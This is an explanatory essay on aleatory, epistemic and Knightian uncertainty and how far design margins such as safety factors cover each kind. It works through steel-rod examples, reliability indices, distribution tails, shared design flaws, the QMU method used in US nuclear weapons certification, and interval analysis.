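# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and which of them a design margin can cover

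## What are aleatory, epistemic and Knightian uncertainty, and what is a design margin?

A design margin is the extra capacity that designers deliberately give a system, such as a bridge or a lift cable, beyond what they expect it to need. They add it because they are uncertain, and risk analysts usually sort this uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) comes from variation that the analyst treats as chance and does not expect to reduce, like the scatter in strength from one steel bar to the next. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Economists divide uncertainty differently. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated uncertainty that people can measure as a probability from uncertainty that they cannot, which is now called Knightian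 uncertainty.

A design margin, such as extra steel, obviously helps when one bar happens to be weaker than its neighbours. It is much less obvious whether it helps when the engineer has misunderstood how the bar fails, and we cannot get far with that question while we use one word for several kinds of ignorance.

### A steel rod and what one can doubt about it

Suppose an engineer hangs a weight of about two tonnes from a steel rod, which pulls on the rod with a force of 20 kilonewtons. The rod comes from a mill whose rods break at 50 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10 kilonewtons. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers, without units, for a structure and its load. The strength of real steel rods varies less.

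Before hanging the weight, the engineer cannot tell whether this rod would break at 50 or at 38. She could find out by pulling it until it breaks, but then she could not use it. Breaking other rods from the mill teaches her more about the mill's output, but it does not reduce the variation in strength between rods. She therefore treats that variation as aleatory.

Her other doubts are epistemic. She estimated the average of 50 from a sample, so it is a little off. If she broke 25 rods, the standard deviation of her estimate is 10/√25, or 2 kilonewtons. With 100 rods it falls to 1, and with 10,000 to 0.1, but the standard deviation among the rods themselves stays at 10. Uncertainty about the value of a number in the calculation is called parameter uncertainty. It also applies to the spread, which she has to estimate from the same broken rods.

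She may also doubt the formula. In the textbook formula for a rod in tension, the breaking force equals the steel's strength per unit area times the area of the cross-section. This holds when the pull runs straight down the middle and the load is spread evenly across the section. If the weight hangs slightly off-centre, or the rod has a notch, the stress concentrates in one place and the rod breaks at a lower load. Doubt about the form of the model is called model uncertainty. More data of the same kind may not reduce it, because she could break ten thousand smooth, well-aligned rods and find the formula right every time, without learning that it fails for notched or off-centre ones.

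Finally, the rod may fail in some way that the engineer has left out of her analysis. Steel tends to become brittle in the cold and to creep (stretch slowly under a steady load) when hot, as Zentuti, Booker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Structural Integrity*. A swinging weight can also crack a rod by fatigue, over many small pulls. An engineer who knows about these mechanisms can include them in her analysis, but they bring parameter and model uncertainties of their own. Completeness uncertainty is the doubt about whether she has included every way the rod could fail. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, holds that designers can never escape it, because new types of failure that nobody could foresee may always turn up.

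Even the simplest case mixes chance and ignorance. The wind load on a building varies randomly, and engineers estimate it from historical records, so their description of that randomness is imperfect but improves as the records grow. Li and colleagues describe the analyst as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

### Why the label depends on the modeller

A metallurgist might trace some of the scatter between rods to how they were made. Suppose the mill has two furnaces, each making half of the rods, and the rods from one average 45 kilonewtons and those from the other 55. The spread is easiest to split up using variance, the square of the standard deviation. The total variance is 100, of which 25 comes from the difference between the furnaces and 75 from scatter within each furnace's output.

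An engineer who doesn't know about the furnaces treats the whole variance of 100 as chance. Once she learns that every rod bears a furnace stamp, 25 of the 100 becomes epistemic, because she could remove it by reading the stamp. Reading it lowers the standard deviation from 10 to about 8.7, though the rod itself has not changed.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, proposed calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends on the modeller's judgement of what they can hope to find out, so two competent engineers with different budgets may label the same scatter differently without either being wrong.

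A panel of the US National Research Council found the same dependence on the choice of model when it reviewed official guidance on earthquake hazard, which told analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty strictly apart. In the National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the panel compared two models of a site in the eastern United States. An analyst can assume that earthquakes strike at random across a zone, at a constant average rate, or that they come from particular faults whose number, position, orientation and state of stress she does not know. Because so little is known about the faults, the total uncertainty and the mean estimate of the hazard are about the same in both models, but the epistemic share is far larger in the fault model.

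Analysts who work through all the epistemic alternatives get a family of hazard estimates, and many prefer to report its median rather than its mean. The median changes when the epistemic share of the uncertainty changes, so anyone who uses it to set a safety requirement is relying, perhaps unknowingly, on a choice of model that the panel considered essentially arbitrary.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is useless for a single bet. In the panel's example, the uncertainty about a coin is aleatory before the toss and epistemic afterwards, while the coin is hidden under somebody's hand, but a rational person accepts the same odds at both moments. Engineers rarely face a single bet, however, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give what seems to be the best reason for keeping the distinction, which is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another.

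Suppose two of the rods hold the weight, either could carry it alone, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being too weak. If that chance comes from scatter between rods, the two are independent, and both fail with probability 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If it comes instead from a 1 in 100 chance that the mill used the wrong alloy for the whole batch, then either both rods are weak or neither is, and both fail with probability 1 in 100. An analyst who treats the doubt about the alloy as scatter will therefore underestimate the chance of dropping the weight by a factor of 100, even though the figure for one rod is the same in both cases.

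The earthquake panel had its own reason, which is that later research may change the estimated hazard after a building is finished. If the estimate rises above a legal limit, the owner faces a large bill for strengthening the building, but if it falls, the owner gains little. So it matters how much of today's uncertainty later research might resolve, even though this makes no difference to today's mean estimate.

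Specialists still disagree about how fundamental the distinction is. Li and colleagues give the traditional account, in which aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure that no amount of data will change, and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer. Taken strictly, that account is hard to reconcile with the furnace stamp, but their practical advice does not depend on it. They want engineers to carry the two kinds through a calculation separately, because imperfect knowledge of the scatter turns the probability of failure from a single number into a range, or a spread of more and less credible values, and the reader of the analysis ought to see that. They think the theory is well understood but that engineers still mix the two, sometimes explicitly.

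An older disagreement about probability itself underlies this one. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that the meaning of the word is still under discussion in their field after more than fifty years of use. Suppose an engineer calculates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rod will fail within ten years. A frequentist takes this as a forecast that about one in every thousand such rods will fail in that time, which can be checked by counting failures. A Bayesian takes it as a degree of belief based on the engineer's present information. Many structural engineers call the figure "nominal", meaning that it holds only relative to a particular model and the observations at hand, and use it to compare decisions consistently. If rods then fail more often than 1 in 1,000, the frequentist's forecast is refuted, but an engineer who treats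 the figure as nominal may have expected the mismatch.

Practitioners also don't always agree on cases that look easy. In *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, an email exchange among risk analysts, Kaizer (2020) maintained that a given sensor has a true aleatory uncertainty, which can be reduced only by changing something in the system, such as the sensor. Scott Ferson replied that sensor noise is epistemic, because averaging repeated readings reduces it. He later allowed that the labels become relative when one looks closely, and compared separating the two kinds of uncertainty to dividing ice from snow. Machine-learning researchers have adopted the same terms, and Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find incoherence in that field's existing discussions of them.

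### Knight's distinction

Knight was trying to explain why profit exists. He reasoned that if businesses knew the odds of every outcome, they could treat losses as a regular cost, as an insurer treats fires, and competition would drive profit to zero. He concluded that profit must come from uncertainty that nobody can price this way. He called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure.

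Knight's test was whether a case can be grouped with similar cases. The odds for a die follow from its symmetry. The odds of a fire in a building do not, but insurers can estimate them from records of many roughly similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has neither symmetry nor records to use, because the decision is too unlike any other. Knight insisted that the manufacturer will still form an estimate, and even a feeling of how far to trust it. But he denied that the manufacturer can calculate the probability of error or find it by tabulating cases. He also thought the difference between these situations is one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique or wholly like anything else.

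Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty differs from the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty is epistemic if more knowledge would reduce it, and Knightian if any probability assigned to it would lack a good foundation. Only some epistemic uncertainty can be given a well-founded probability. The engineer's uncertainty about the mill's average strength is epistemic, and she can measure it very well. After 25 tests, it is 2 kilonewtons. Her uncertainty about whether a new alloy will fail by some mechanism that nobody has recorded is also epistemic, but she has no group of cases to count.

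Knight's urn is another example. One man knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each; another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The first man has to bet as if the chances were equal. His uncertainty is epistemic, and he can reduce it if he is allowed to sample the urn. If he draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this a hundred times, he will have a respectable estimate of the proportion. Uncertainty that looks Knightian at first can therefore become measurable later, provided that somebody can collect instances.

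Knightian uncertainty is roughly the part of epistemic uncertainty for which neither a count of past cases nor a sound theory gives the probabilities. If an engineer knows how rods vary, she has a probability, so her uncertainty is not Knightian. If nobody has ever measured the variation, her uncertainty about it is epistemic because she lacks that knowledge.

Bayesians may object that no uncertainty is Knightian, since a person can always state a degree of belief. Knight partly agrees. He concedes that someone facing a single isolated decision acts on a felt probability, whether or not anything supports it. The disagreement is about how useful such a number is, and Hansson thinks it is of little use for many engineering hazards. For instance, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and he doubts that anyone can put a meaningful probability on how people will react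 to a new and untested design. He also uses "uncertainty" more broadly, to include cases in which even the possible outcomes are unknown. This includes completeness uncertainty, where the engineer has no event to assign a probability to.

### Capacity, demand and margin

Capacity is what a system can bear before a given kind of failure, and demand is what its use imposes on it, in the same units. Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, writes the comparison as

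G = capacity − demand,

and defines failure as G < 0. For the average rod G is 50 − 20 = 30 kilonewtons. That difference is an additive margin. The ratio, 50/20 = 2.5, is a safety factor. Both are design margins, though Hansson keeps the phrase "safety margin" for the additive kind; his example is the minimum distance that keeps aeroplanes apart.

A safety factor adds more capacity as the load grows, while an additive margin adds the same amount at any load. For a load of 200 kilonewtons, a factor of 2.5 requires a capacity of 500 kilonewtons, and an additive margin of 30 kilonewtons requires 230. A factor therefore suits errors that grow with the load, and an additive margin suits errors of a fixed size, such as an error of so many metres in an aeroplane's reported position.

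A safety factor also means little unless one knows which values of capacity and demand went into it. Engineers have typically taken a low value for strength and a high one for load, then applied the factor on top, as Zentuti and colleagues describe. If the engineer takes 35 as a cautious strength for her rod and 25 as a cautious load, the factor is 1.4 rather than 2.5, though the rod and the weight on it are the same. She cannot tell from either factor how likely the rod is to break, because that also depends on the scatter in capacity and demand. Engineers account for scatter with the reliability index β, which is the distance between mean capacity and mean demand, measured in standard deviations of capacity minus demand.

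People have surely always built things stronger than necessary, but numerical safety factors are fairly recent. Hansson traces the term to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics, and reports that the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Zentuti and colleagues write that the practice then went unchallenged for about a century, and that engineers sometimes called the numbers "factors of ignorance".

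That nickname raises the question of what the extra material is for. Zentuti and colleagues describe a forged steel foot pedal. With a safety factor of 3, typical for such a part, the section had to be 33 millimetres deep, while a calculation based on the scatter in strength and load gave 22 millimetres. They see the difference as potential overdesign and wasted steel, which it is if the calculation left nothing out.

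A safety factor normally refers to one failure mechanism. Hansson notes that designers may require one factor against plastic deformation, in which the metal stays stretched, and another against fatigue. The rod's 2.5 is a factor against a single steady pull. For fatigue, the engineer would need a different capacity, such as the number of swings the rod survives, and a different demand, the number of swings in its working life. If the rod survives two million swings and its job involves four million, its factor against fatigue is 0.5, and it will break in service even though its factor against a steady pull is 2.5. She has to name the mechanism before she can calculate either factor. Standard accounts nevertheless say that safety factors should also cover unknown failure mechanisms. She can't calculate a factor for those, so the only margin against them is whatever extra steel was added for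 the known mechanisms.

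## How much margin does known variation need, and what changes when the numbers are in doubt?

The engineer can calculate how much margin she needs for a failure mechanism that she knows and can measure. Her steel rod has a mean capacity of 50 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 10, and a mean demand of 20. Suppose the demand also varies, with a standard deviation of 4, because the weight swings a little. The average rod easily holds the average load, so she needs to know only how often a weak rod will meet a heavy load.

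### From scatter to a safety factor

Let R be the capacity and S the demand, with means μR and μS and standard deviations σR and σS. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and that neither depends on the other. The difference R − S is then also normal. Its mean is μR − μS and its variance is σR² + σS², because the variances of independent quantities add up even when we subtract one quantity from the other. The rod fails when the difference drops below zero, so the reliability index is

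β = (μR − μS)/√(σR² + σS²).

The probability of failure, Φ(−β), is the share of the bell curve more than β standard deviations below its mean. For the rod, β is 30/√116, or about 2.8, and Li and colleagues give the probability of failure as 2.7 in 1,000.

To find the safety factor that a given β requires, we can measure scatter in relative terms. Let V be the standard deviation divided by the mean, and let n be the safety factor μR/μS. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by μS gives

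β = (n − 1)/√(n²VR² + VS²).

Squaring both sides turns this into a quadratic equation for n, with the solution

n = [1 + β√(VR² + VS² − β²VR²VS²)]/(1 − β²VR²).

Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, derived an equivalent formula for NASA.

Suppose capacity varies by 10% (VR = 0.10), demand varies by 20% (VS = 0.20), and the engineer wants a β of 3.8. The square root is 0.210 and β²VR² is 0.144, so n is (1 + 3.8 × 0.210)/(1 − 0.144), or about 2.10. The probability of failure is about 7 in 100,000. The steel rod has a larger factor, 2.5, but is nearly forty times as likely to fail because its capacity varies by 20%.

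If the factor stays at 2.10 while the variation in capacity doubles to 20%, β falls to about 2.4 and the probability of failure rises to about 9 in 1,000, more than a hundred times what it was. A safety factor therefore doesn't show how safe a design is unless the scatter is also given. For a structure that can fail in several ways, Elishakoff advises choosing the factors so that each kind of failure is equally unlikely, which generally means a different factor for each.

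Scatter in capacity requires a larger safety factor than the same scatter in demand. When capacity varies by 20% and demand by 10%, the engineer needs a factor of about 4.3, compared with 2.1 when the two figures are swapped. A thicker rod of the same steel has a higher mean capacity but also a proportionally larger standard deviation, so part of the added steel only offsets the added scatter. Elishakoff gives the extreme case of an exponentially distributed quantity, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A factor of 2.3 gives 90% reliability if the load varies this way and the strength is fixed, but the same reliability requires a factor of more than 9 if the strength varies this way and the load is fixed.

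Some targets for β cannot be met by raising the safety factor n, because β never exceeds 1/VR, as Elishakoff shows. If capacity varies by 30%, that limit is about 3.3, so no safety factor can bring β to 3.8. The middle column of the table gives the factor that the formula requires as the variation in capacity grows, with demand still varying by 20%.

| Variation in capacity (VR) | Factor needed for a failure probability of 7 in 100,000, normal distributions | The same, lognormal distributions |
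|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.84 | 2.13 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 2.29 |
| 15% | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| 20% | 4.51 | 2.90 |
| 25% | 20.3 | 3.36 |
| 30% | none is enough | 3.93 |

A factor calculated from cautious values is a little more informative. Elishakoff describes a "characteristic" safety factor, which divides a strength that 95% of parts exceed by a load that only 5% of loads exceed. In the example with n = 2.10, the characteristic factor is about 1.32. If the variation in capacity doubles while the means stay the same, it drops to about 1.06, so an engineer who used it would at least notice that something had changed.

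All these figures also assume that capacity and demand are independent. Cold weather might make a cable more brittle and also make it contract and pull harder, so that weak cables and heavy loads tend to occur together. With a correlation of −0.5 between capacity and demand, the β of 3.8 falls to 3.1, and the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 1,000. A positive correlation lowers the probability of failure. Elishakoff mentions structures in which the stronger members are also stiffer and therefore take more of the load.

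### Why the tails matter

The last column of the table uses the same means and standard deviations, but with a lognormal distribution instead of a normal one. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normally distributed, so the quantity itself can't be negative, and its upper tail is longer than a normal distribution's. Engineers use both distributions for strengths and loads, and the two look much alike near the average.

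When capacity varies by 30%, the normal distribution assigns a strength below zero to about 4 rods in 10,000. Negative strength is impossible, but in the calculation these rods fail under any load, and they already outnumber the failures the target allows, so no factor is enough. With lognormal distributions, a factor of 3.9 is enough. When capacity varies by 10%, lognormal distributions require a larger factor than normal ones, because the lognormal distribution of demand has a longer upper tail. A factor of 2.10 then gives a failure probability of about 3 in 10,000, four times the figure from normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations.

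Testing a hundred rods would probably not show the engineer which distribution is right. In the example with n = 2.10, a failure most probably involves a rod about 2.75 standard deviations weaker than average and a load about 2.6 standard deviations heavier than average. Only about 3 rods in 1,000 are that weak, so there is a three in four chance that her sample would include none. She would have good data on the stronger rods, but her results would look much the same whichever distribution is right because she would have almost no data on rods weak enough to fail.

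Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, counted the arbitrary choice of distribution among the limits on using probability in design. They found it especially severe when designers demand high reliability and have little information, as they do when choosing the tails for load and resistance. One response is to agree on a convention. In *Reliability*, part of its model code, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) asks engineers to calculate failure probabilities from standard types of distribution, and to test any other type against representative data. Engineers who follow the code will get comparable answers, but the tails they assume may still be wrong.

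Even when the tail of the distribution is correct, a margin based on it covers only the failures the model describes. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues point out that structures do not typically fail from a chance peak in an ordinary load, the case these formulas address. Failure mechanisms missing from the model need a separate argument.

### When the average itself is in doubt

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows the true averages and the true scatter. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, imagine a world without chance variation, in which everything about a structure and its load could be predicted exactly. An engineer who knew the values could design the structure to carry the greatest load it will ever meet and nothing more. But if she had any doubt about them, she would need a margin even though nothing varied.

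She can calculate this margin too, if she can say how large her ignorance is. Take the example with n = 2.10 again, and measure everything in units of the mean demand, so that the mean capacity is 2.10 with a standard deviation of 0.21. Suppose that she hasn't tested any rods from this mill and has estimated the mean capacity from the records of other mills. She thinks her estimate is unbiased but could easily be off, with a standard deviation of 0.25. This is parameter uncertainty, and its variance adds to the others:

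β = 1.10/√(0.21² + 0.20² + 0.25²) ≈ 2.9.

The probability of failure rises from 7 in 100,000 to about 2 in 1,000. To bring β back to 3.8, she needs a factor of about 2.56, or 22% more capacity. This holds if the doubt stays at 0.25 however thick she makes the rod. If she is instead unsure of the strength of the steel, the doubt grows as the rod gets thicker, and she needs a factor of about 2.84.

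A margin can therefore cover ignorance if someone can quantify it. Because this uncertainty is epistemic, the engineer could also reduce it. If she breaks 25 rods from the mill, the standard deviation of her estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.04, and β returns to nearly 3.8 without any extra steel.

The figure of 2 in 1,000 is an average over very different possibilities. About 2 rods in 100 will fail if the true mean capacity is two standard deviations lower than she thinks, but only about 2 in a million if it is one standard deviation higher. Li and colleagues prefer to show this spread. For the rod with a factor of 2.5, they let each mean be wrong by up to 10%, the standard deviation of capacity range from 9 to 11, and that of demand range from 3 to 5. Even these modest doubts leave the failure probability anywhere between about 5 in 100,000 and 3 in 100. They consider this range too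 wide to be useful, and would first find out which further data could narrow it. Designing every structure for the top of the range would be safe, but in their view it can be overly conservative.

The average also hides the fact that if the engineer has overestimated the mean capacity, the same error applies to every rod from the mill.

### A hundred units with a shared error

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 units of some device, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. The chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If the 1% is instead the chance of a flaw in the common design that makes every unit fail, the chance that all 100 work rises to 99%, but the chance that all 100 fail rises to 1%.

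The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Which case is worse depends on how many failures the owner can tolerate. If a single failure would be a disaster, such as a leak from any one of a hundred chemical tanks, she is much better off with the shared flaw, since the chance of at least one failure is 1% instead of 63%. If she can tolerate a few failures but would be ruined by losing everything, the shared flaw is far more dangerous.

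As with the two rods that might share the wrong alloy, redundancy (having spare units that take over when others fail) helps only if failures are independent.

Extra capacity works differently because it goes into every copy. If the shared error is an overestimate of the mean capacity, raising the factor from 2.10 to 2.56 protects all the rods at once. Hanging the weight from a second rod of the same steel would help only by reducing the load on each. A margin covers an error only if it is larger than the error and applies to the same quantity. For example, a thicker rod will make up for steel that is 15% weaker than its label, but it won't keep a clasp from opening by itself.

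If failures are independent, the owner learns very little about the other 99 units from a successful test of one. If the units share a flaw, testing one under realistic conditions may reveal it, and the manufacturer can then correct the design. An organisation that cannot test its complete product therefore loses its best protection against shared flaws.

### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

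A moratorium on nuclear tests took effect in 1992, but the directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, still had to report every year on whether the weapons were safe and reliable. In 2001 the laboratories began to use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. Analysts divide a weapon's operation into stages called gates. At each gate some measurable quantity has to reach a threshold, and the analysts compare the margin above the threshold, M, with the total uncertainty, U.

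The National Research Council's *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2009 review, gives an unclassified example. A detonator needs 100 volts, and tests show that this threshold varies by no more than 5 volts. The engineers supply 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the uncertainty (U) is 5 + 10 = 15 volts, so M/U is 3.3. If the ratio is well above 1, the analysts can be confident in the gate. If it is close to 1 or below, they have to examine the gate more closely.

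*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a study by the JASON group of scientific advisers, uses a petrol engine to explain why estimating how far the final explosion might deviate from its design works poorly. If the spark is strong enough, the fuel burns and releases almost the same energy however strong the spark is, but if it is too weak, the fuel doesn't burn at all. The usual method for combining errors fails near such a "cliff", because it assumes that a small change in the input makes a small, roughly proportional change in the output. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far the spark is above the minimum strength needed to ignite the fuel.

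M/U resembles β, since both divide a distance by a measure of uncertainty, but U has no fixed meaning. If the 5 and 10 volts are absolute limits, the detonator always gets enough voltage and any ratio above 1 is enough. If they are standard deviations of independent normal distributions, β is 50/√(5² + 10²), or about 4.5. If each is two standard deviations, β is about 8.9. M/U is 3.3 in all three cases. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting the uncertainty, which lowers the detonator's ratio to 2.3.

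The required ratio depends on the tails of the distribution. Eardley and colleagues calculate that, if U is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 by their definition gives more than 99.8% assurance. They say only that the ratio must be far larger for a distribution with long tails, such as the Lorentzian, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink very slowly. For 99.8% assurance of exceeding a threshold, the design value must be about 160 half-widths above it if the distribution is Lorentzian, whereas three standard deviations are enough if it is normal. There are too few data on the nuclear parts of a weapon to establish which distribution applies, so the laboratories estimate it from simulations and expert judgment.

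Eardley and colleagues thought the analysis should also account for the experts' own fallibility. They proposed counting how many of the nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests had confounded their planners, and guessed from informal conversations that the number was about 24, or 2%.

Wallstrom (2011), in *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, a talk at Los Alamos, was more critical. When a quantity has no strict limit, analysts often get a finite U by cutting off its distribution at some point. This treats everything beyond the cut as impossible, which Wallstrom calls the worst possible choice, because no tail can be thinner than zero. In his example, a system with four gates works only 83% of the time even though every ratio exceeds 1. That figure fits a cut at two standard deviations, because each gate then holds with probability 95.4%, and 0.954⁴ is about 0.83.

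The method can also be too strict. In another of Wallstrom's examples, one quantity is subject to four independent errors. An analyst who adds up their limits assumes that all four will be at their worst together, and so concludes that the margin is too small, although the system works 99.99% of the time. Wallstrom proposes calculating an explicit probability that the system works, and repeating the calculation with many possible distributions. He argues that users of any method assign some probability to the tails, whether or not they say so. This is his answer to the possible defense that QMU has the advantage of not requiring distributions.

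### Why Sandia's authors keep the two uncertainties apart

In the Sandia white paper *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) object to treating QMU as a set of ratios. A reader who sees only M/U can't tell how the analysts arrived at U, including how much of it is variation between devices and how much is missing knowledge. They want analysts to quantify the two separately.

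One reason is that the two rest on different evidence. Analysts can describe variation with probabilities if they have enough measurements. Missing knowledge includes doubts about whether a computer model has the right form, and probability may not be the right way to describe some of these doubts. Pilch and colleagues think people often overlook that known variation must also be treated as lack of knowledge when analysts have too few data to describe it. This applies to the engineer who has broken only five rods, because her figure for the scatter is mostly a guess even if she calls the scatter aleatory.

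The two kinds of uncertainty also lead to different decisions. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a later chapter of the 2009 review, illustrates this with two invented devices. One is loosely manufactured, so 90% of the copies work and 10% don't. Copies of the other are practically identical, but nobody knows the exact properties of its materials, so there is a 90% chance that all copies work and a 10% chance that none do. An official who hears only "90%" in both cases would not know that a spare is useful only for the loosely made device.

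The review therefore recommended that the laboratories look into reporting a "probability of frequency", an idea that Pilch and colleagues credit to Kaplan and Garrick. Analysts give the probability of each possible success rate instead of a single figure. For the loosely made device, the success rate is almost certainly 0.9. For the other, it is 1 with probability 90% and 0 with probability 10%. For a real system, analysts can calculate these probabilities by running one simulation inside another. The outer simulation picks a possible value for each unknown quantity, such as the strength of a material. The inner one holds those values fixed, simulates many devices that vary in the usual way, and counts how many fail. After many rounds, the analysts have a distribution of failure rates.

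One difficulty is that deciding which inputs belong in which loop is partly a matter of the modeller's judgement. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, simulated the pressure at which a nuclear reactor weld with corrosion cracks would rupture, and moved uncertain inputs from one loop to the other. They concluded that the lessons a decision-maker would draw are unlikely in general to stay the same after such relabelling, so analysts who want to keep the distinction need more consistent grounds for sorting the inputs. That seems a good reason to publish the sorting along with the result, but not to merge the loops, since the merged figure would be the same for both of the invented devices.

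Even with the two kinds of uncertainty separated, Pilch and colleagues think that quantified uncertainty is no strict substitute for safety factors, redundant systems and good design, because some unknowns will remain unquantified. They also advise analysts to widen input ranges beyond what they can justify, to see whether performance drops sharply just outside the range they believe in.

### What the 2009 review found missing

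Congress had requested the review partly to learn whether QMU could help certify a proposed new warhead without a nuclear test. In the National Research Council's *Summary*, the committee called the method "sound and valuable" and urged the laboratories to expand its use. But it found large gaps, most of them in how the method handled uncertainty.

The laboratories had put much of their effort into parameter uncertainty, which they studied by varying the inputs of their simulation codes and recording how much the outputs changed. This method does not cover errors in the codes themselves. The committee noted that the codes omitted some physical phenomena, including some that scientists already thought might be important, and represented others only crudely. It added that the codes might also omit phenomena whose importance nobody had recognised. The method also relied on the unstated premise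 that an imperfect code is good at calculating how sensitive the real weapon is to such changes.

Another gap was that the laboratories did not estimate numerical error separately. Simulations divide space and time into small steps, and even the best supercomputers could not make the steps small enough to remove the resulting error. When a simulation disagreed with an experiment, the laboratories could therefore mistake numerical error for a flaw in the physics. They also adjusted four parameters, known as "knobs", until the codes matched data from past tests. The committee judged that these knobs represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. A code adjusted this way will match old tests whether or not its physics is right.

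The laboratories had not identified every gate, and their work on the gates they had identified was also incomplete. An unlisted gate has no M/U, and the ratios for the other gates do not show that it is missing. The laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. They were also making little use of their own specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chances of rare accidents by tracing the sequences of events that lead to them. The committee suggested a full assessment of this kind for each type of weapon.

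The most basic problem was estimating a code's accuracy in cases that nobody had tested. Comparing a code with experiments is the only way to measure its error, but the committee saw no clear way to infer from past comparisons how accurate the code would be for an experiment not yet done. Few past underground tests had taken place near the thresholds where accuracy matters most. The committee accepted that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test if its design was close enough to tested designs. It asked them to look for ways to quantify "closeness", though they would still have to rely heavily on expert judgment to do so.

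## Can a margin help when no probability can be given?

So far the engineer has quantified every uncertainty, even if only by guessing a standard deviation. Hansson argues that engineers use safety factors partly because this is not always possible. The calculation itself may be wrong, for instance, and it is hard to see how anyone could allow for that within the same calculation. But an engineer who cannot say how likely an error is may still be able to say how large an error the rod would survive.

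### The largest error a safety factor survives

Let the estimated demand be 1 and the estimated capacity be n, so that n is the safety factor. Suppose that the true capacity may be lower than the estimate by a fraction h, and the true demand higher by the same fraction. At worst, a rod with a capacity of n(1 − h) has to bear a load of 1 + h. It holds if

n(1 − h) ≥ 1 + h, or h ≤ (n − 1)/(n + 1).

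A factor of 2.1 therefore covers errors of up to 1.1/3.1, or about 35%, in both capacity and load at once. The steel rod's factor of 2.5 covers errors of up to 43%, at which point its capacity has dropped from 50 kilonewtons to 28.6 and the load has risen from 20 to 28.6. An additive margin is divided equally between the two quantities, so the rod's 30 kilonewtons cover an error of 15 in each.

The engineer needs no distribution for this, nor must she assume that capacity and demand are independent, because the formula already covers the case where the weakest rod carries the heaviest load. But she learns nothing about how often rods will fail. In the earlier example with normal distributions and a factor of 2.10, about 4 loads in 100 exceed the estimate by more than 35%, but only about 7 rods in 100,000 fail, because a weak rod rarely carries a heavy load. The rod is sure to survive errors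 within the range and may well survive larger ones.

Rearranging the formula gives the factor needed for a given error h: n = (1 + h)/(1 − h). Errors of 50% require a factor of 3, errors of 80% require 9, and errors of 90% require 19. Most of this comes from error in the capacity. A 90% error in demand alone requires a factor of 1.9, while the same error in capacity alone requires 10. If the true capacity could be close to zero, no factor is enough.

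Using the same h for capacity and demand is a choice. If the engineer trusts her load estimate more and allows it only half the percentage error, a factor of 2.1 covers errors of up to 42% in capacity and 21% in demand.

### Ranges instead of distributions

Interval analysis extends this reasoning to longer calculations. The analyst replaces each uncertain number with its lowest and highest possible values and works out the lowest and highest possible results. If both of the rod's figures may be off by up to 40%, its capacity lies between 30 and 70 kilonewtons and its load between 12 and 28. Capacity minus load then lies between 2 and 58 kilonewtons, so the rod holds.

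Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked an email list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two numbers when one lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the other lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the interval answer, that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third wanted to use probabilities, and most of them treated all values within each range as equally likely.

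If the two numbers are also independent, which is the default in most software, the product exceeds 0.18 less than 3% of the time. But the problem allows the numbers to always be 0.4 and 0.5, which would make the product always 0.2. Ferson calls the probabilistic answer overconfident, though he allows that it may be reasonable for someone trying to represent a single fixed number. His criticism depends on interpreting probability as frequency. A Bayesian could reply that the equal chances describe only the analyst's beliefs.

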